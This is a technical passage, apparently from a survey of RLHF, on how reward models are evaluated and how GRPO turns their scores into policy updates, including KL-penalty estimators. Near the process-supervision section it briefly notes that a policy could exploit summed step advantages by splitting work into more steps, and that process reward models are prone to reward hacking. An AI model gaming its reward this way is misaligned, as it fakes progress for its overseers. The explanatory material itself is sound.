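However, a reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair 84% of labellers prefer the same response. Two random labellers then agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.73$, but a model that always sides with the majority matches a random labeller's choice 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but no model can do better than 73%. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 73% and 84%.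 *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which puts the ceiling between 63% and 76%.

Reward models can still fall well short of these limits on ordinary chatbot prompts. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models against human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, excluding ties. A public reward model predicted the winner in 57% of 195 coding pairs and 71% of 120 maths pairs. A proprietary one predicted it in 74% and 88%.

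### RewardBench and its successors

Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of disagreement by using pairs in which one response is verifiably worse. An item in *RewardBench* consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response with a subtle flaw, such as a bug or a false statement. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The prompts fall into four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some rejected responses are polished answers to the wrong question, and the launch post for Ai2's *RewardBench* lists these among the common pitfalls for reward models. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute.)

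The best models have nearly exhausted this benchmark, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder one. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one above all three. Guessing gives 25%. The final score is the plain average over six categories:

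- Factuality, where the rejected responses contain errors, often deep in the text.
- Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check.
- Maths, with answers that the researchers verified by hand.
- Safety, which covers when to refuse a request and when to comply.
- Focus, where the rejected responses drift away from the question.
- Ties, where many answers are equally good.

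The last category has its own scoring rule. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should outscore every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses marks. During training, that difference would push the policy towards "red", even though both answers are correct.

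Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because they must win three comparisons instead of one. A model that wins each comparison with probability 0.95 wins three independent comparisons with probability $0.95^3 = 0.86$. But the models also have a real weakness on precise instructions, where 14 of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored below 50%.

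The table shows results Liu and colleagues reported for their strongest reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. The table includes two other benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies the style of the responses, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which include real users' votes.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
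| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses | 50 | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench | Pick the correct response, whatever its style | 50 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the correct response out of four | 25 | 86.5 |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct response out of two | 50 | 83.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | Predict which response a user voted for | 50 | 79.8 |

The lowest score is on the benchmark closest to what people usually mean by human preference, probably in part because users disagree with each other.

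The top scores on RewardBench 2 have changed little since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for a language-model judge that follows a written procedure and can use tools, and 86.0 when the judge also gets reference material for each item. The best conventional reward model in that comparison, a version of the one in the table trained on less data, scored 84.1.

Newer benchmarks cover specialist areas. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal responses, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they generalise across people with different preferences. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogues, shows that rankings on general benchmarks can transfer poorly to a specialist area. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 chose the better response in 73% of counselling pairs, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same series did so in 76%. The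 leading model got 84% of pairs right but picked the best of several responses only 61% of the time.

### Length, formatting and other biases

RM-Bench measures how much style affects the scores. Each correct and incorrect response comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings, lists and bold text. On easy comparisons the correct response has the richer style, on normal ones the styles match, and on hard ones the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives accuracies for several Skywork reward models:

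| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, Gemma 2, 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Second series, Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Second series, Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, trained on the largest dataset | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model did worse than a coin toss on the hard comparisons. A rough estimate of why assumes that correctness and style each add a fixed amount to the score gap, and that the rest of the gap is normally distributed noise. The accuracies in the first row then imply that correctness adds about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise and richer style about 0.7, so a wrong answer in a richer style beats a correct one in a plainer style more often than not. In the last row, correctness adds about 1.9 and style about 0.2, so the style bias remains but rarely decides the outcome.

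The cause seems to be the training data more than model size. *Patterning in Practice* also reports results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the first series' preference data, and its accuracies of 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4 nearly match those of the 27-billion-parameter model.

RM-Bench's hard comparisons vary length and formatting together, so they don't show how much each contributes. The summarisation work showed that length alone affects the labels. Responses in a GRPO group usually differ in length, so a length bonus raises some above others and does not cancel when the group's mean reward is subtracted.

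A reward model can also learn to favour agreement with the user if labellers prefer responses that endorse what they wrote. None of the six categories in RewardBench 2 isolates this tendency or social bias, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is free of either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares social bias with RewardBench results across 27 models and concludes that models with better results are not always less biased.

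Malik and colleagues found another bias by having reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank the output of the language model it was built from higher than other reward models did. This is a problem when comparing chatbots, but a bonus that applies equally to everything one policy writes has no effect in GRPO.

### Does a better benchmark score give a better policy?

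A reward model's benchmark score correlates strongly with the quality of its choices when it only has to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* reports a similar relationship for code and maths.

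The results differ when the reward model is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from Ai2. That starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching training prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
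| Three weak ones of the same kind | 42, 22 and 6 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Two built from Tulu, with other training prompts | 66 to 67 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad result. But among the nine decent models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy. The three reward models with the highest scores barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so even a modest mismatch between policy and reward model can limit how much the policy improves.

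These runs used PPO with a single starting policy, and Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. But other papers report similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top models. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, as evidence that pairwise accuracy is only weakly related to the quality of the resulting policy.

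Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that this is one reason why accuracy is an incomplete guide. They study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

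$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still produce scores with a tiny variance if it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce.

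In the earlier toy example, scores of 10 and 11 gave an average update of +0.25. If the scores were 10 and 10.01, the ranking would be just as accurate, but the average update would be +0.0025. Training would need about a hundred times as many steps to make the same initial progress.

Razin and colleagues' first theorem extends this to language models. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The policy then needs time of at least order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward it stands for. To prove it, they show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins and the policy stays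 in the flat region for a long time.

The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded and that the policy chooses tokens through a softmax, as language models normally do. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The paper's second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, because the inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others. This result needs a stronger assumption, a "tabular" policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible response. In a real network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

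A third theorem, also for tabular policies, shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. A reward model may distinguish well between one policy's likely responses but give nearly equal scores to another's.

Razin and colleagues then tested these ideas by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences so that they could measure the "true" reward exactly. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels and made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's scores by a factor of 1,000 on half of the training prompts. The sixth had perfect accuracy and very low variance, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first two epochs or so, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM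 itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall.

Across the six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. Six is a small sample, and the artificial model strongly affects the result, since shrinking the scores on half the prompts nearly removes those prompts from training. In similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all of these experiments, although in one of them the correlation was still only 0.29.

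High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. Razin and colleagues also used GRPO to train three policies of about 1 billion parameters with each of four public reward models. For every policy, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most, but never raised the true reward the most. The lowest-variance model raised the true reward the most for two of the three policies, though for one of them the differences were within the noise. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

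### Ranking responses from one policy

Most benchmarks compare responses that differ more than those in a GRPO group, which all come from one policy. RewardBench 2 takes responses from 20 language models, and for some items the researchers told a model to insert factual errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that arose naturally than with inserted ones.

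Suppose each score equals a response's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The same reward model would then order two responses correctly 86% of the time if they differ in quality by 1.5, but only 64% of the time if they differ by 0.5.

Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models. The models agreed with ArmoRM on 80% to 86% of pairs from UltraFeedback, where the responses come from many language models, but on only 64% to 76% of pairs sampled from the policies about to be trained. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so at 70% accuracy a reward model puts about eight pairs in the wrong order.

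Ranking several responses by how well they follow instructions is also difficult. *Skill-RM* reports results on IF-RewardBench, which scores rankings by Kendall's correlation (the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). The 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 averaged 0.13 on IF-RewardBench, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly if ties are ignored. Gemini 3 Flash, the best general language model in the comparison, averaged 0.51, or about 76%.

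Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, give evidence that some of the score differences within GRPO groups are noise. They used the same Llama reward model and pulled the scores of two responses closer together when its hidden states for them were similar. This improved the trained policies on all three chat benchmarks, by up to 6.3 points (on Arena-Hard). Shuffling the hidden states among the responses made the results worse than with plain GRPO. The reward model's hidden states therefore contain useful information that is missing from the final score.

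Training the reward model on the policy's own responses somewhat improves its ranking of such responses. In the Pythia experiments, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ordered 59% of the policy's pairs correctly, and one trained only on the policy's pairs ordered 66% correctly. The second model was much worse on UltraFeedback, with 63% correct against the first model's 76%. A mixture that used the policy's pairs for three quarters of the prompts kept nearly all of the benefit with a small loss of accuracy on UltraFeedback, scoring 66% on the policy's pairs and 73% on UltraFeedback.

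All of these accuracies apply to responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. As training updates the policy, its responses gradually become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. To check whether the ranking is still reliable halfway through a run, developers would have to sample new pairs of responses from the current policy and have people label them.

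## From scores to group-relative advantages and a policy update

GRPO turns the reward model's scores for a group of responses into advantages, and these determine how the policy changes.

### The algorithm

Shao and colleagues define one GRPO step as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and freeze a copy of the current policy. This copy is the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. For each prompt $x$, sample a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the old policy.
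3. Score each response with the reward model to get $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
4. Subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

5. Give every token of response $y_i$ the advantage $A_i$.
6. Take one or more gradient steps to increase the objective below, then start again with new prompts.

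The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big\},$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad k_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - 1 - \log u_{i,t}.$$

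- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over groups sampled from the old policy.
- $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before that token.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ and $\varepsilon$ are the probability ratio and the clipping limit from PPO.
- $k_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy at that token, and $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty.

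Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each response the same total weight regardless of its length. This has side effects that later versions of GRPO try to avoid.

Shao and colleagues also describe an iterative version with an outer loop. After a number of steps, the current policy becomes the new reference policy. The reward model then trains further on responses from the current policy, with 10% older data mixed in to limit forgetting. The KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the latest reference policy, so the policy can move a long way from the supervised model over several rounds.

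### A worked group of four

If the reward model scores four responses to a prompt 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.5. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.49, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.295, so the standard deviation is 0.543.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.7 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.47 |
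| 4 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.37 |

(Some software divides the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which is the default in PyTorch. The standard deviation is then 0.627, and all four advantages shrink by 13%.)

Training makes responses 1 and 4 more likely and responses 2 and 3 less likely. Whether a response's advantage is positive or negative depends on the rest of its group. If the policy had written a response that scored 1.5 in place of response 3, the mean would have been 0.95 and the advantage of response 4 would have been −0.59, even though its own score would have been the same.

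The advantages in a group always sum to zero. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio $\rho$ is exactly 1, so the reward part of the objective is also zero, however good or bad the responses are. Its gradient is not zero, so training proceeds normally. The GRPO loss is therefore a poor guide to progress, and the average reward is a better one.

In this example of the clipped update, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the KL term is left out. If a token from response 1 and a token from response 3 each had a probability of 0.50 at sampling, gradient steps raise the probability of the first token until it passes 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2, and lower the probability of the second until it passes 0.40, where the ratio is 0.8. Beyond these limits, each token's objective becomes flat.

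| Ratio $\rho$ | Response 1 ($A = 1.29$) | Response 3 ($A = -1.47$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.90, still pushes up | −1.18, flat |
| 1.0 | 1.29, pushes up | −1.47, pushes down |
| 1.3 | 1.55, flat | −1.91, still pushes down |

The top left and bottom right cells describe tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the same network weights, so an update that makes one response less likely can also lower the probability of tokens in a good one. In the bottom right cell, the size of the push is $\rho$ times the advantage, with no upper limit, so a bad token that has become three times as likely as it was at sampling gets three times the push.

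Clipping applies to each token separately. If each token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$ times as likely without any token reaching the limit. Lambert describes a variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, that clips one ratio per response instead. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so the response's length does not inflate it.

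Clipping had no effect in the original experiments because Shao and colleagues took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. Clipping matters only when there are several updates per batch. For this case, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later DeepSeek model, adds a safeguard that drops a response from the reward part of the update if its advantage is negative and its tokens are, on average, much less likely under the current policy than they were at sampling. Token-level clipping would let some of that response's tokens still contribute to the update. The rule also catches discrepancies between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, which can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

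### What the normalisation cancels

Preference labels leave a constant $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt. Adding it to every score in a group raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation alone:

$$\frac{(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c)}{s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. Scores of 101.2, 100.4, 99.7 and 100.7 give exactly the advantages in the table above. Shao and colleagues mention this fit between the two methods as a point in GRPO's favour, since reward models learn from comparisons on one question and GRPO uses their scores only for such comparisons.

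PPO has no such guarantee. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt can lead PPO to different updates, even when the critic starts from the same state. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 for every prompt, but the reward model adds 3 to every score on this one. Response 3, the worst in the group, then scores 2.7 and has an estimated advantage of +2.2, so training makes it more likely until the critic learns the offset.

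The size of this problem depends on how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that this share can be anything from zero to almost one without any change in the preference loss. A critic has to fit all of the between-prompt variance before it can be useful. Initialising the critic from the reward model, as in InstructGPT, probably gives it rough estimates of the offsets from the start, and a perfectly trained critic would remove them as completely as the group mean does.

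Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If every score doubles, the mean becomes 1.0, the standard deviation becomes 1.086, and the advantages stay the same. More generally, replacing $r$ with $a(x)\,r + c(x)$ doesn't change GRPO's update as long as $a(x)$ is positive, even if $a(x)$ differs between prompts. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so this holds only approximately for groups with nearly equal scores.) A developer can therefore switch to a reward model with a different scale without retuning the learning rate. A transformation that preserves only the order of the scores can still change the advantages, because the spacing between scores determines the mean and the relative sizes of the advantages.

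The division also affects the KL penalty, since it applies to the scores and not to the penalty. Factoring out $1/s$ gives

$$A_i - \beta k = \frac{1}{s}\big(r_i - \bar r - \beta s\, k\big),$$

so in units of the reward model's score, the penalty's coefficient is $\beta s$ instead of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$, it is 0.022 in the worked group and only 0.002 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the differences in score, where the reward model sees the least difference between responses. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, subtract the mean and skip the division.

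### The group mean, the critic and the leave-one-out mean

PPO's critic costs more than a group mean, but it can assign credit within a response. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction of the remaining reward before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward at that token. PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change in the expected outcome when the policy generates token $t$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later changes. This method is called generalised advantage estimation.

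Suppose response 1 has three parts. The critic predicts a final score of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.9 after the first part and 0.6 after the second, and the reward model then scores the whole response 1.2. If we treat each part as one token and ignore the KL penalty, the successive changes in these values are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.6. With $\lambda = 0$, these changes are the advantages, so PPO discourages the middle part even though the whole response scored well. With $\lambda = 1$, each part's advantage is the final score minus the prediction before it, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. GRPO would give all three parts 0.7 before dividing by the group's standard deviation. The critic's part-by-part advantages help only if its predictions for unfinished text are accurate, and experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that they often are not.

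In RLOO, with the mean of the other scores as the baseline, the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

For the worked group, this gives 0.93, −0.13, −1.07 and 0.27. Lambert derives the second equality, which means that RLOO and GRPO without the division differ only by a constant factor.

RLOO's baseline does not depend on the response it applies to, so it introduces no bias. GRPO's group mean includes $r_i/G$, so it does depend on that response, but the resulting bias is small. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, when the baseline is the mean of all $G$ responses, the expected gradient summed over the group is $G-1$ times the true gradient instead of $G$ times. The expected update is 25% too small with four responses and 1.6% too small with 64, but it points in the right direction, and a slightly higher learning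 rate would make up for the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gradient more seriously, because the standard deviation also depends on the sampled responses and varies from group to group, so no fixed learning rate can compensate for it.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critic's prediction at each token | Mean of the other $G-1$ scores | Mean of all $G$ scores |
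| Division by the group's standard deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Networks in training | Policy and critic | Policy | Policy |
| Responses needed per prompt | One | At least two | At least two |
| Advantage within a response | Varies by token | Same for all tokens | Same for all tokens |
| KL penalty | In the reward, at each token | In the reward, summed over the response | In the loss, at each token |
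| Clipping | Yes | No | Yes |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the critic as typically the same size as the policy. In a common mixed-precision setup, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per weight, while a frozen one takes 2. Before counting intermediate results, PPO with four networks of 7 billion weights each needs about 252 gigabytes, or about 140 without the critic.

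Sampling in groups need not require generating more text. A budget of 1,024 responses covers 1,024 prompts with one response each, or 16 prompts with 64 responses each. Each GRPO batch then covers far fewer prompts, but larger groups make the baseline more precise. If scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean of the other responses differs from the true average by about $0.58\sigma$ in a group of four and $0.13\sigma$ in a group of 64. With RLOO, this error raises the variance of the advantages by 33% and 1.6% respectively, compared with a perfect baseline. Most of the gain in precision thus comes from the first few responses, and the main reason to use a very large group would be to find rare good responses.

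*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) directly compares GRPO and PPO with a learned reward model. Quality was measured with a separate "gold" reward that stands in for true preferences, which peaked at 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. This is a small difference on one benchmark, and the peak values do not show what happened afterwards, but the result is consistent with the earlier RLOO results.

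### Scoring steps instead of whole responses

The procedure so far uses outcome supervision, which means one score per response. Shao and colleagues also give a version with process supervision, in which a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Let $R$ be the set of all step scores in the group, across all responses. The method normalises every step score with the mean and standard deviation of $R$, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps:

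$$\tilde r_i^{(j)} = \frac{r_i^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t} \tilde r_i^{(j)}.$$

In an example with two responses of three steps each, the six scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.238.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, scores | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Response A, normalised | 1.68 | 0.84 | −1.26 |
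| Response A, advantages | 1.26 | −0.42 | −1.26 |
| Response B, scores | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Response B, normalised | 0.00 | −0.84 | −0.42 |
| Response B, advantages | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.42 |

The second step of response A scored well above average, but training makes it less likely because a bad step followed it. This is reasonable only if the second step caused the mistake. The sum also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps that each score half a standard deviation above the mean give the first step an advantage of 5, while five such steps give it 2.5. A policy could exploit this by splitting good work into more steps.

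Shao and colleagues found that process supervision beat outcome supervision on two mathematics benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Process supervision is harder to use with human preferences, because labellers normally compare whole responses, and a letter or a piece of advice has no obvious steps to score. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) adds that step-level labels are expensive and that learned process reward models are especially prone to reward hacking.

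Their main result is that GRPO with ordinary outcome scores already assigns some credit to steps whenever responses in a group begin with the same tokens. Suppose responses 1 and 3 in the worked group share their opening sentence. That sentence receives an advantage of +1.29 from one response and −1.47 from the other, an average of −0.09. It would receive the same advantage if its score were the mean of the two responses' scores, 0.45, since $(0.45 - 0.5)/0.543 = -0.09$. The opening of the best response in the group therefore becomes slightly less likely.

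Sullivan and Koller prove that this equivalence holds in general if all tokens have equal weight in the loss and the policy takes one gradient step per batch. One drawback they identify is that a shared opening gets more weight the more responses contain it. Responses often shared openings in their mathematics training runs, and training reached its best results about twice as fast when they corrected for this weighting. How much the effect matters for chat responses depends on how often a policy starts several answers to one prompt with exactly the same words.

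### Moving the KL penalty into the loss

In PPO-based RLHF, each token's reward includes a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which affects the critic and the advantages. GRPO instead subtracts the penalty directly from the objective. Shao and colleagues did this for simplicity, so that the advantages would depend only on the scores.

Moving a penalty from the reward to the loss can make it change the weights quite differently, because training software treats the reward as a fixed number but differentiates everything in the loss.

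An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so software estimates it from the tokens the policy actually sampled. Three estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, are in common use. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$K_1$ follows directly from the definition of the KL divergence. GRPO uses $K_3$, which adds $u - 1$ to $K_1$. This term makes the estimate less noisy and prevents it from being negative. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because $u$ averages $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$ under the policy.

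For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193. $K_1$ is 0.47 for the common token and −0.92 for the rare one, while $K_3$ is 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.193 under the policy, but the standard deviation is 0.55 for $K_1$ and 0.20 for $K_3$.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

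$K_3$ is thus a good way to measure the divergence. It is a worse way to reduce it, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. A change in the weights affects both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. The gradient of the average has a part for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K] + \mathbb{E}[K\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta].$$

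A penalty in the loss contributes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K]$, and a penalty in the reward contributes only $\mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. For $K_1$, the term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K]$ is zero, so putting the penalty in the reward gives the complete gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. For $K_3$, neither term is zero, so either placement on its own gives an incomplete gradient.

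*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four combinations by training a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The table lists the results beside the gradients for the two-token example, taken with respect to the log-odds of the common token. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers this token's probability from 0.8 towards the reference value of 0.5, as it should.

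| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training, according to Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | +0.222 (correct) | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several settings |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | +0.300 | Stable |
| $K_2$ in the loss | +0.222 (correct) | Not tested |

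With $K_3$ in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy away from the reference, so the collapse is unsurprising. Unlike $K_3$, $K_2$ estimates the value poorly, averaging 0.172 in the example against a true value of 0.193, but its gradient is exactly right.

GRPO's own combination gives a gradient in the right direction but for a different quantity. Tang and Munos show that it is the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Both divergences are zero when the two policies are equal. Once there is a reward to maximise as well, they lead to different policies:

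$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \quad \text{(intended)}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^* - r(y)} \quad \text{(swapped)},$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are two possible responses with scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the better-scoring one ends up at 99.3% with the intended penalty and 91% with the swapped one. The difference is much larger when the reference policy gives the better-scoring response a probability of one in a million. It then ends up at 0.015% with the intended penalty and 80% with the swapped one.

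That is worrying with a learned reward model, because a response the reference policy almost never writes is also one for which the score is least trustworthy. These figures describe an ideal optimum for whole responses. In real training, the policy would have to sample the rare response before it could reinforce it, and GRPO applies the penalty token by token. The same weakness is visible at the level of tokens, though. In the first gradient step on a batch, GRPO multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by

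$$A_i + \beta\,(u_{i,t} - 1).$$

Since $u$ cannot be negative, the penalty subtracts at most $\beta$ from a sampled token's advantage. With $\beta = 0.04$, a token from response 1 in the worked group keeps a weight of at least 1.25, even if the policy makes it a million times as likely as the reference policy does. With $K_1$ in the reward, the token's own penalty would be $0.04 \times \log 10^6 = 0.55$ and would keep growing as the policy made the token more likely.

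Tang and Munos describe another gap in any penalty that enters the loss one token at a time. A token may be normal in itself but lead to text that the reference policy would hardly ever generate. A loss computed separately at each token does not penalise the earlier token for what follows. Putting the penalty in the reward can account for this, because PPO sums later rewards and RLOO sums the penalty over the whole response.

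### Corrections to the penalty

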